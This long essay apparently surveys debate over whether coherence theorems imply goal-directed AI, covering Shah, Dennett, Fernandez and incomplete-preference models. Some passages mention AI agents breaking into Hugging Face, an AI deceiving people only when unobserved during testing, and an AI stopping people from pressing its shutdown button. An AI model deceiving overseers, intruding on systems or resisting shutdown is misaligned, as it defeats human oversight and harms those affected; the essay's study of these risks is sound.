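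Another way to defend the view is to attribute suitable beliefs to the system. Suppose the cart does want fuel, and believes there is a 10% chance that finishing a third lap will bring a delivery of 100 units. It then expects to end with 10 units if it circles and 9 if it stands still. Ending with an empty tank doesn't refute this explanation, because the cart thought that result 90% likely. Ngo points out that we could insist on reasonable beliefs, but there is no agreement about what makes a starting belief reasonable.

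In practice these gaps are often easy to fill. One critic objected that Shah's slogan had misled people into thinking that coherence arguments rarely apply to real systems. He argued that limited resources are everywhere, and that even a bacterium searching for food has to use them efficiently. Combined with that fact, a coherence theorem makes falsifiable predictions about the bacterium. Shah agreed that when someone studies a particular system, it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource, and the theorems then have real content. He was objecting to people who reason about an AI knowing only that it is intelligent, and who therefore can't identify its limited resources.

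### What functions over states leave out

Restricting utility to states also excludes goals that nobody would call incoherent. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. Records of earlier readers may not survive, so no single state of the world determines whether she has succeeded. He credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

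A small calculation shows that the difficulty isn't confined to unusual ambitions. Suppose a patrol robot passes two junctions, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both but doesn't mind which way. We try to train it with a score for each turn that depends only on the junction and the direction. Let l₁ and r₁ be the scores for left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ the scores at the second. The two routes the owner wants are worth l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂. The two routes she doesn't want are worth l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. Both pairs add up to the same total,

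(l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = (l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂),

so the wanted routes can't both score higher than the unwanted ones. No choice of scores expresses a simple instruction to turn the same way twice.

If the robot remembers its first turn, and we count that memory as part of the state at the second junction, the problem disappears, because we can give 1 for a turn that matches the memory and 0 for one that doesn't. But each such addition brings functions over states closer to functions over histories. If the delivery cart kept a complete log, every sequence of moves would end in a different final state, and whatever the cart did, we could say it had been trying to reach that state. One participant in the later debate extended this argument to the whole world. As far as physicists know, the basic laws of nature never destroy information about the past, so a preference for never telling a lie is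 technically also an inscrutably complicated preference about the exact state of the world on 1 January 2050.

Shah drew the same conclusion. He doubted that appealing to "world states" would make the coherence argument work unless the states were very coarse and recorded only the features people care about. The argument then depends on a judgement about what matters, and that judgement doesn't follow from any theorem.

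Two readers suggested ways to let utility depend on the past to a limited extent. Under the first suggestion, each state adds utility in proportion to the time the system spends in it. Suppose an hour is worth 5 to the cart at A, 3 at B and 1 at C. Over nine hours, staying at A is worth 45, and dividing the time equally is worth 27. An equal division can be best only if the three values are equal, and then every other division is just as good. This rule excludes the trivial utility function, but it also excludes the preferences of a tourist who wants to see all three cities and of Ngo's author, for whom a reader in year 500 has no value if there was none in year 499.

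The other suggestion came from Vanessa Kosoy, a reviewer who thought Shah's core argument was correct. She proposed restricting the claim to what she called instrumental reward functions, which she said would make it less empty. Roughly, these functions let the past affect reward only through its effect on what the system could later observe. Suppose two carts both stand at A with six units of fuel, one because it drove a lap and the other because it leaked. If nothing has recorded the difference, no later observation could reveal it, so the carts must receive the same reward. If one of them has an odometer it can read, they may receive different rewards. The restriction gives a principled rule for which traces of the past count, but it constrains little when a system keeps good records, as most computers do.

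### Intelligence without goals

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't infer that a system has goals from the fact that it maximises one. Shah gives three examples of systems that seem to have no goals: the twitching robot, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a table listing a random action for every possible history. All three maximise a utility function, and nobody could exploit them in any obvious sense, because they don't want anything they could lose.

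Shah answers the natural objection that none of these systems is intelligent by arguing that they could be. The agent that picks actions by their first letter might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and can work out how to bring about different results, but has no influence on what the agent does. He says that refusing to call such a system intelligent makes having goals part of the definition of intelligence.

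Nobody would build such a thing on purpose, and Shah agrees "wholeheartedly" with that too. But that is a fact about the people and processes that build machines, and he only wanted to show that the argument needs such a fact. The author who spotted the gap in Shah's construction pointed out that the random table also runs into a physical limit. If a system receives one of two possible signals at each step, its table needs 2³⁰⁰ entries for the 300th step alone, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any policy that a real machine follows over a long period must be regular enough to store. Shah accepted the broader point, but answered that a robot that twitches at random is easy to build, so the physical limit excludes most policies but not all the aimless ones.

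Shah's argument also applies to the common claim that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. The claim makes sense when the error concerns a broad concept, such as whether people care about their experiences being real, but it doesn't hold for every utility function. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by accident gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the worst it can lead to is a stubbed toe. Shah concludes that we should say "goal" when we mean goal, because functions that contain errors of the dangerous sort are a small, special subset of all utility functions.

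He makes an exception for a system that calculates with a utility function written into it. He expects such a system to be goal-directed most of the time. A function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, and simple functions seem more likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### The exchange of 2026

In 2026, Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Shah's post. He gave a version of the taxi loop in which an AI pays a penny for each of three swaps of fruit and ends with the fruit it started with. He argued that almost any training that grades later outcomes will remove such loops, as evolution does in animals, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Training would also remove an enormously strong preference for histories with circular trades in them, so the possibility that an AI might have one does not rebut the argument. He thought that AI agents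 showed this effect of training when they succeeded in breaking into the company Hugging Face that summer.

A defender of Shah replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that has to be supplied. The second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will pursue the dangerous subgoals. On this reading, Shah's point is just that the second part doesn't apply unless the first is true. The defender gave the example of an agent whose only desire is to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment. However competent it became at satisfying that desire, it would not gather resources.

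He agreed that training can fill the gap, since developers do train AI systems on outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning where an automatic check decides whether the model has succeeded. He thought there were several other ways to fill it, and said we should by default strongly expect powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he thought Yudkowsky's earlier writings had taken this premise for granted, and that this was a real oversight. Because no theorem rules it out, it may be possible to design an AI that also cares about how it gets its results.

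Suppose the delivery cart's owner trains it on where it ends up and how much fuel it has left. The cart stops circling, as Yudkowsky expects. Training has removed behaviour that wastes fuel, but we can still build a trivial utility function over histories from whatever the cart now does. Now suppose the cart also picks up a rule against crossing bridges. If no shortest route in training crosses a bridge, the rule wastes no fuel, so training does not penalise it. When the owner moves the cart to a town where avoiding the bridge takes two extra units of fuel, the cart will waste them on every trip. More varied training would catch more rules of this kind, and a rule that wastes a lot of fuel in many situations is unlikely to survive it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives strong reason to expect training to remove large and frequent waste, but much weaker reason to expect it to remove a preference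 about means that wasted nothing during training.

The defender also imagined a pretend stock market in a classroom, run by teenagers who don't care about making money and only want the prices to show their favourite numbers. Nobody would take the huge, obvious opportunities for profit. Another participant answered that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players who behaved coherently. That seems right if some players want money and the others can go broke. But if the teacher hands out fresh play money every morning, the prices could keep showing the teenagers' favourite numbers all term. The defender replied that the analogy assumed what was in dispute, since the question about AI is whether it will care about outcomes in the first place.

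The disagreement was partly about the meaning of "coherence arguments". The participant who defended the market said the term had always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's point about training, so Shah's title was false. Shah's defender thought the term had always meant the step from caring about outcomes to maximising utility, and that a forecast of how companies will train their models was a different sort of claim.

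Very little of the mathematics was still in dispute. Yudkowsky maintained that the objection failed, though he asked whether he was missing something. But others who worry about goal-directed AI had long accepted Shah's proof. One reviewer who shared that worry called the post's main thrust true and proven in its first section, and another participant in 2026 thought the title false but the argument valid on its own terms. Some in this group don't think utility functions over states are needed. One, who believed that Yudkowsky agreed with him on this, expected smart AIs to optimise a utility function over whole trajectories of the universe. He meant this as a claim about how the AIs would think, and granted that coherence arguments show only that they would behave as if they had such a function.

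Shah also conceded some points. One reviewer thought that "an agent won't give away unlimited money for nothing" was a coherence argument, and that it implied some goal-direction. Shah suggested that "coherence theorems" might have been a clearer term for what he meant, since no theorem forbids him to give the money away, which he might do if he trusted the other person to use it better. He accepted that expected-utility maximisation is not an empty description if we know what a system would do in situations other than the one we observed, and said that in that case he might change the post's title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. When he wrote the post, he did not expect developers to reach general intelligence just by applying deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns from rewards. He later thought they might, and so expected powerful AI systems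 to be more goal-directed than he had supposed, although he still didn't think it clear that the method leads to goal-directed systems.

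## The view that the model is right when it predicts best

Shah's construction lets us fit a utility function to any behaviour once we know the behaviour. A stricter test is whether we learn anything new about a system's behaviour by treating it as having goals. Daniel Dennett proposed this test for beliefs and desires almost forty years before Fernandez proposed a very similar one for utility functions in reply to Shah.

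### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction. In the physical stance, an observer works out what a system consists of and applies the laws of physics. In principle this should work for anything, but it is usually far too slow. In the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

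An observer who takes the intentional stance has to decide what beliefs and goals a rational agent in the system's position would have, and Dennett gives default rules for this. The agent believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available, and it wants basic things such as food, comfort and survival. An observer who credits it with a false belief or a self-destructive desire needs a special explanation of how it came to have one. With these defaults, the observer can assign most of the beliefs and desires before seeing the behaviour, whereas Shah's construction derives the utility function from the behaviour.

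People use this strategy on each other all the time, and it also works on many animals and some machines. A trapper can design a better trap by thinking about what an animal knows and what it wants to avoid. A chess player can predict that a computer will leave her knight alone, because the computer would lose a rook a few moves after taking it. The predictions are often imprecise. In a typical position with forty legal moves, perhaps six are reasonable, and the player may have no idea which of them the computer will choose. But she has ruled out the other thirty-four without knowing anything about the computer's circuits.

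An observer who is free to attribute any beliefs and desires could apply the strategy even to furniture. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. If it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett rejects this interpretation because it gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to match. The trivial utility function for the twitching robot has the same fault.

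On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance gives many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and there is nothing more to having them. People can choose whether to take the stance, but their choice doesn't affect whether its predictions come true, so whether a system has beliefs isn't a matter of taste. Dennett compares the stance with astrology. If birth dates predicted what some people would do, it would be a matter of fact which people those were. As far as anyone knows, there are no such people, while billions of people are predictable from their beliefs and desires.

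### Patterns as short descriptions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the test more exact by measuring the length of descriptions. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can be described by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few dots wrong, a rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions make a shorter description. For example, if the rule takes 50 bits and each exception takes 10, a picture with twenty wrong dots takes 250 bits. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody can find that description.

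Sending a short name for the picture, such as "F", saves nothing if the receiver needs a key containing all the picture's information to know what the name stands for. Dennett points out that a system able to name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

The shortest exact description may not be the most useful one. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both can get rich. Which rule is better depends on how much errors cost and how much time the bettor has.

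Predicting a system from its goals can take far less computation than applying its underlying rules. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying this rule. In principle, somebody could arrange about ten trillion cells into a working computer and have it play chess against itself. An observer could then predict the grid by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could look for White's best move. She can do the second in her head, but it is riskier, because the chess program may play badly, or stray cells may drift in and break the computer.

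### Fernandez's argument

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts that the twitching robot perfectly maximises a utility function, but he denies that this makes it an optimisation process. He says a system is an optimisation process only if we can predict it more efficiently by modelling it as one than by modelling it mechanically or, as he also puts it, only if it is a good idea to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. The chess program meets this requirement, but the robot does not.

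"Efficiently" can mean two things here. The first is that the model takes less time or computation to use. Predicting the chess program's move by looking for a good one is less accurate than working through the source code, but it saves so much work that the lost accuracy is usually worth it.

The second meaning is that the model is shorter to state. Fernandez imagines sending somebody a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. One candidate prints "twitch" over and over. Another simulates the whole world, works out the consequences of every movement the robot could make, and picks the movement that scores highest on the robot's utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. If the robot twitches in a complicated rhythm, or stops at a certain time, the first program has to be longer. Fernandez claims that it will still be shorter than the second as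 long as the twitching doesn't seem aimed at anything. He doesn't prove this, but there is good reason to expect it, because the second program must also contain the rhythm, in its utility function, and must simulate the world as well.

He draws a conclusion from each meaning. A system *seems* goal-directed to you if you predict it best by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. Its behaviour *is* goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by modelling it that way, give or take a constant that depends on the programming language.

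Fernandez's standard is stricter than Dennett's. A robot that twitches every two seconds shows a real pattern by Dennett's definition, because "every two seconds" is shorter than a list of all the twitches. For Fernandez, the expected-utility model must also beat mechanistic models, and a mechanistic model of this robot can be very short because it need only mention the two-second interval. But he defines expected-utility models loosely. He thinks the details of the theory may not matter much, and that it is probably enough if it is useful to credit the system with something like preferences and a fairly accurate picture of the world that it can use to compare possible actions. His argument may therefore justify treating a system as an agent without showing that its choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

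### Counting the bits

For example, a hypothetical robot moves around a warehouse with 100 cells, and in each cell it can move north, east, south or west. Specifying one of four moves takes two bits, so a lookup table with a move for every cell takes 200 bits.

The goal model consists of a planner and a goal. The planner is a program that takes a floor plan and a goal cell, finds the shortest route from the robot's current cell, and returns the first move. When several moves are equally good, it returns whichever comes first in a fixed order. Suppose the planner takes 150 bits to write down. Naming the goal takes about 7 more, since seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cells. Anyone can see the floor plan, so neither model has to include it.

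| Robot | Mechanistic model | Goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the charging point | 200 bits (table) | 150 + 7 = 157 bits |
| Makes a randomly chosen move in each cell | 200 bits (table) | 150 + 200 = 350 bits |
| Always tries to move north | about 10 bits (rule) | more than 150 bits |

For the robot that heads for its charging point, the goal model reproduces the whole table and saves 43 bits. The saving grows with the number of robots, because we write down the planner only once. Describing ten robots with ten different charging points would take 2,000 bits with tables, but only 150 + 10 × 7 = 220 bits with the goal model.

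The goal model does badly when the table's entries come from rolls of a four-sided die. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, possible tables. The planner can produce all of them only if each has its own utility function, and specifying one of 2²⁰⁰ functions takes 200 bits. The utility function then takes as many bits as the table itself, so the planner's 150 bits only make the description longer. Simple goals won't help, because the planner can produce at most 100 of the 2²⁰⁰ tables from the 100 goal cells.

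We could try to save space by saying that the robot's utility function gives 1 to whatever move it makes. But nobody can use the word "whatever" here without the table, just as nobody can use the letter "F" for the picture without one. Fernandez compares this sort of theory to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

The third robot is most like the one that twitches. In a warehouse with no interior walls, it behaves exactly as if it wanted to reach the north side. A goal model would predict every move correctly, but so would the rule "north", which takes about a fifteenth of the space to write down.

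The models give different predictions when the layout changes. Suppose a new shelf changes the best move in 20 cells. The goal model still predicts the first robot without revision, because it takes the new floor plan as an input. The old table is wrong in all 20 cells. Correcting each cell takes about 9 bits, 7 to name the cell and 2 to give the new move, or about 180 bits in total. If the shelf blocks the robot that always tries to move north, the goal model wrongly predicts a detour, while the short rule correctly predicts that the robot will keep pushing against the shelf.

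The first robot's success depends on how it chooses its moves. Another robot could have the same 100 moves stored in its memory, with no way of changing them. The two robots behave identically until the shelf arrives, and the goal model describes each of them in 157 bits. Afterwards, the robot that plans goes round the shelf and the other drives into it. So a short description of past behaviour is a good guide to new situations only if whatever produced the behaviour will respond to those situations in the same way.

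The two kinds of efficiency can also conflict. The planner is shorter than the table, but an observer using it has to search for a route, whereas she can read a move straight from the table. If she needs an answer quickly and expects the shelves to stay where they are, she may reasonably prefer the table.

### Why optimisation should produce systems with goals

Fernandez thinks people will do best to model most systems more intelligent than themselves as expected-utility maximisers, or something close, but he leaves the argument for another post. One could argue for it from how such systems come to exist.

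Suppose the warehouse company tests thousands of control programs in 1,000 different layouts, and keeps the ones that reach the charging point fastest. The best move in a given cell varies from layout to layout, so the successful programs can't always make the same move there. In every layout, though, their behaviour ends at the charging point, so an observer looking for a short description should start with that outcome. Separate tables for the 1,000 layouts would take 200,000 bits, while the planner and its goal still take 157 bits if the charging point is always in the same cell.

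This argument depends on how varied the tests are as well as on how strictly the company selects. If the company had tested the programs in only one layout, a program with the right 100 moves stored in memory would have scored as well as a planner. The company could then have kept either one, so an observer would have no reason to expect the winner to cope with a new shelf.

The layouts also have to vary enough to separate the outcome the company scores from anything that usually accompanies it. If a green lamp hangs over the charging point in all 1,000 layouts, a program that goes to the lamp will score as well as one that goes to the charger. An observer who says the robot wants to recharge and another who says it wants to reach the lamp will make the same predictions until somebody moves the lamp. Dennett goes further in the case of people, and thinks two interpretations of the same woman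 could be equally reliable over the long run yet disagree even about whether she will kill herself, with no deeper fact to show which describes her real beliefs.

Dennett also says that selection preserves some regularities because they are good design. Birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics, although birds contain no statement of those principles, and a system can likewise follow a sensible rule of thought without containing a statement of it. He argues in *True Believers* that we can safely take the intentional stance towards people because evolution designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He adds that this is true but explains very little about how the brain does it. Similarly, the company's tests give us a reason to expect programs that reach the charging point, but they don't show whether those programs contain anything like our planner.

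Unlike the argument from selection, which is about causes, Fernandez's definition takes no account of how a system came to exist. The bottle cap fails it despite being designed. Lightning, which nobody designed, can pass it for some observers. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best path to the ground, so the way to protect a water pump is to make another, better path more obvious to it. That model is useful to someone who doesn't know the physics.

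Shah joined the two ideas when he summarised Fernandez's argument for a newsletter. He wrote that we should model a system as an expected-utility maximiser only if it is the result of an optimisation process, such that this is the best model we have of it. Fernandez did not state the condition that the system must result from optimisation. A robot that came together by accident and found its way round every new shelf would fail that condition, but it would count as an optimisation process by Fernandez's definition. A system's origin is still useful evidence, especially before anybody has built it, when there is no behaviour to model. At that stage, what its developers will select for may be the best guide to which model will later predict it.

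### The laptop with moods

Shah replied that he had proposed a similar account of goal-directedness in the post before the one Fernandez criticised. He thought it was important for explaining what people mean by the term, but he argued that it applies to too many things to support a case for AI risk. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals, and since they lack technical expertise, this may be the best model they have, but it gives them no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world.

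Fernandez's distinction between seeming and being goal-directed provides part of an answer. A laptop can seem goal-directed to somebody who knows little about computers, even though the shortest program that predicts it makes no use of goals. In a similar example from Dennett, people with little mechanical aptitude may find it helpful to say that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but an engineer can understand the mechanism without saying so. Dennett finds it intolerable to say that the same object has beliefs for one observer and lacks them for a cleverer one, so he insists that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact.

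The relatives' model also has a limited range. Suppose an aunt thinks her laptop gets tired. She correctly predicts that it will slow down towards the end of the day and run better after a rest. This happens because programs accumulate in its memory and a restart clears them. But her model also implies that the laptop will recover if she closes all the programs and leaves it idle overnight without restarting it, and that it will slow down after a day of demanding work in a single program that uses little memory. Both predictions could easily fail. By contrast, the assumption that a chess program is trying to win still predicts well in positions that have never occurred before. Dennett requires a model to give many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, and the aunt's model gives few.

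Even with these replies, the first meaning of efficiency doesn't provide a basis for predicting danger. A person may have no better model of a system because they know too little about it, so Shah thought the argument revealed more about our state of knowledge than about the actual risk from AI. But he also considered Fernandez's post compatible with his own. He had wanted people to base arguments about risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and he thought Fernandez had done that.

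The first meaning can also fail when an observer knows too much. Dennett discusses an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians able to predict people by calculating the motion of every particle. The Martians would not need to treat us as having beliefs or goals. They could predict the finger movements of a stockbroker about to order 500 shares in General Motors, and the exact vibrations of his voice. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern unless they also saw that he could have placed the order with many different movements and had the same effect on the market.

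Dennett then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human who overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this only by tracing a vast number of physical events, including the braking at a distant junction that prevents a collision. To him, the human's ability to predict the arrival from so little information would look like magic. The example favours the second meaning of efficiency, because the short description in terms of beliefs and desires exists whether or not the Martian needs it.

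### The harmless mouse

A reply to Shah's comment said that Fernandez's definition is meant to explain why a mouse, for example, behaves like an agent, and that the definition would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous. On this account, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimiser in our best model of it becomes more powerful.

This view separates whether a system has goals from what it can achieve. If we want to predict where a mouse will go in a kitchen, it helps to assume that it wants food and is afraid of the cat. Our best model also includes a short list of things the mouse can do. It can squeeze under a door or chew through a bag of rice, but it can't open the refrigerator or call for help. Someone who ignored those limits and asked what she would do to get the food would make worse predictions.

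The reply also covers the laptop, because even if the relatives were right to attribute goals to their laptops, the optimisers in their models would be very weak. But the reply also means that being "best modelled as an expected-utility maximiser" isn't enough to show that a system is dangerous. We also need to know how much the system understands and how many ways it has to act. The definition doesn't specify either of these, or which means the system will adopt.

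### Testing the model before seeing the behaviour

Another commenter on Fernandez's post liked the definition because people want efficient models anyway, and because a system that meets it is probably the kind that might deceive people and later turn on them. But the commenter doubted that it would help with the most important question, whether a proposed design for an advanced AI is a system of that kind. One way to find out whether the expected-utility model fits is to work out how the system behaves and compare that with the behaviour of various maximisers. If we can do that, we can probably just see whether the system deceives us. The other way is to notice that its structure resembles an algorithm for maximising expected utility, but then we might as well predict its behaviour directly from the structure.

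The first half of this objection is weaker for a system that we can observe. Suppose somebody watches the warehouse robot in 30 of its 100 cells and finds one charging point that explains all 30 moves. If the robot's table were random, the chance that any of the 100 possible goals would match all 30 moves would be about one in 10¹⁶. She needed only a sample of the behaviour to choose the goal model, and she can now use that model to predict the 70 moves she has not seen.

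The objection is stronger for behaviour that differs from anything in the sample. An AI that deceives people only when it can get away with it might never do so during testing, just as the limits of the robot with its moves stored in memory don't show until somebody adds a shelf. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a later LessWrong essay, notes that we can require the model to predict a system in situations unlike those we have observed. But for the model to do this well, we would want it to reflect what causes the behaviour, which would require further assumptions about how the system thinks or what its training tends to produce.

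Those assumptions bring in information about the system's structure and history, as the commenter said they would, but inferring the system's goal is still useful. If an engineer finds a route planner in the robot's code and sees which cell it takes as its goal, she could in principle calculate the robot's moves for each new layout directly from the code. It is much easier to conclude that the robot is heading for that cell and use the floor plan to predict its route. That prediction is only as reliable as her reading of the code, and if the robot hasn't been built, she can't yet check it against the robot's actual moves.

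## The view that optimised systems often fit another model better

Fernandez compared the expected-utility model with models that include no goals. Other models include something like preferences but no single utility function. In these models, a system may leave some options unranked, behave like a committee whose members each have a veto, or act on habits triggered by particular situations. People who favour these models can accept that selection removes waste such as the taxi loop, but they deny that a system must maximise one utility function to avoid such waste.

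### Options that a system does not rank

Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. The completeness axiom then requires her to be indifferent between them, and someone who is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one is slightly improved. For example, if she is indifferent between two pots of $10, she will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to the egg may leave her as undecided as before, even though she would prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

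Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, calls this a preferential gap in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). No utility function over the prizes fits it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, which would make the dollar worth nothing to her. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, write that such gaps are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that orthodox decision theory provides no guidance for people who have them.

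Thornley's title is aimed at a claim made by many writers on AI, that certain theorems show any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated options. He went through the theorems they cited and found none that states this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments show how a bookmaker can guarantee that someone loses money, but they constrain the person's beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences. One reader objected that these are obviously theorems about coherence, so the title was false. Thornley didn't mind a looser use of "coherence theorem", provided that nobody used it to conclude that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

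### The egg, the album and the missing dollar

An argument from losses might rule out gaps, even if no theorem does. Thornley discusses one that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Johan Gustafsson took up in a 2022 book. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The woman owns A. She knows that a dealer will offer to swap it for B and then, if she accepts, to swap B for A−. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them, so she might accept both swaps and end up a dollar poorer.

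The woman's preferences permit each swap but don't require it, unlike those of the passenger in the taxi loop, which lead her to take every ride. The woman can therefore protect herself by following a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, the rule forbids A−, and she keeps the album. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so by her own standards she has lost nothing.

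Thornley also shows that the rule never makes her act against a preference, if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A, and the rule now forbids X because X is worse than A, leaving only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. But then she would have foreseen that turning down A would leave her only worse options, and she would have kept A.

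Gustafsson has a stronger version in which the woman's preferences compel her at every step. It assumes that what is rational at a given point doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree she can no longer reach, so the egg she gave up can't count against accepting A−. Thornley replies that capable machines may well not follow this principle, because a machine has a good reason to consider what it turned down. His reply also affects the other axioms, since Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

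One reader pointed out that the rule takes up memory that an agent might put to better use. The reader also doubted that it would help in a hostile environment, where a sheep, for example, can't simply refuse a wolf's attack.

Refusing every swap that she doesn't positively prefer can also make the woman miss a gain. Suppose the dealer offers B for A and then A+, the egg with an extra dollar, for B. She keeps A and misses A+. In a later discussion, Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, which deals with this case. She rules out any result she could reach that is worse than another, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. Here she rules out A, because A+ is better, and ends up with B or A+. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proves that a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences, if they follow a similar rule and plan ahead, never accept a sure loss or pass up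 a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

Uncertainty does make the model harder to use, because philosophers disagree about what gaps imply for gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody tapes a dollar to the first box. The two boxes then offer the same chances of the same prizes, except that the first adds a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the woman has no preference between the egg and the album, even with the dollar added to one of them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that in cases like this she is rationally required to prefer the box with the dollar. A rival principle allows her to take either.

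In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with a principle that seems obvious. The principle is that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible prize in the first to some possible prize in the second. So anyone who predicts a system using a model with incomplete preferences must also choose a rule for comparing gambles, whereas the expected-utility model already includes one.

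### Whether the gap closes in practice

A reader of Thornley's post argued that an agent following his rule would eventually appear to have complete preferences. Every option it turns down restricts what it will accept later, so after enough trades an observer might see only a consistent ranking. Thornley said he was still working on this worry. Another reader held that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. Thornley answered that coherence arguments yield no predictions until somebody specifies what the preferences are about, such as prizes or whole sequences of trades. Once somebody has done so, an observer can detect a gap in the agent's preferences from its behaviour.

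In a reply written with Eric Chen, Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, anybody can predict where it will end up. But it could have gone either way, and it might choose differently if given the same choice again.

The agent does lose some of this freedom when offers surprise it. Suppose the woman swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers her the egg minus a dollar. Under the rule, she must keep the album, although she doesn't prefer it. Petersen proves a limit to this effect for cases without chance events. Suppose her options fall into classes, and she can compare options within a class but not between classes. One class might be eggs with various sums of money and another albums with various sums. Then at least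 as many options will remain open to arbitrary choice as there are classes, however many surprise offers she gets. With these two classes, she can always choose freely between the best egg and the best album.

Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to build an AI that has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button. John Wentworth, an AI-safety researcher, worried that an AI following Petersen's rule would pick a plan at the start, perhaps one in which nobody presses the button, and from then on act as if it had complete preferences and stop people from interfering. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, but he had not yet worked out how they would combine with his own rule.

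They were partly talking about different predictions. Saying that the mule prefers hay works just as well for a single journey, but a preferential gap better predicts its choices over a hundred mornings, especially if it still sometimes chooses each option after a farmer adds a handful of hay to the bale. For a shutdown button, the prediction that matters may be about a single choice.

### Committees whose members have a veto

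In 2019, John Wentworth proposed modelling some systems as committees. Each member has a utility function, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. His main example was a financial market, which he thought could be impossible to exploit even if it didn't maximise any single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) illustrates the model with two people sharing a pizza.

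| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Somebody occasionally offers John and David a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer it. Suppose they start one evening with mushroom and are offered anchovy, then pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy, and both accept the pepperoni. The next evening they start with anchovy and are offered mushroom, then pepperoni. David vetoes both, so they keep the anchovy.

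The same three toppings were available on both evenings, but the pair ended up with a different one each time. A single chooser who ranked the toppings and took every improvement would have finished with a top-ranked topping on both evenings. A single ranking still doesn't fit if anchovy and pepperoni are equally good, because anchovy would then also be better than mushroom, and the chooser would have accepted it on the first evening. Unlike a single utility function over toppings, the committee model predicts that the result depends on the starting point.

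The members don't have to be separate people. Wentworth argued that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit can be viewed as such a committee. But a model that fits so many systems can be as uninformative as a trivial utility function. Five toppings allow 20 possible swaps, so listing which ones the system accepts takes 20 bits. There are 120 possible rankings of the toppings, so each member's ranking takes about 7 bits. Two members therefore take about 14 bits, which is shorter than the list, but three take about 21. The committee is a useful summary only when a few members' rankings account for many choices.

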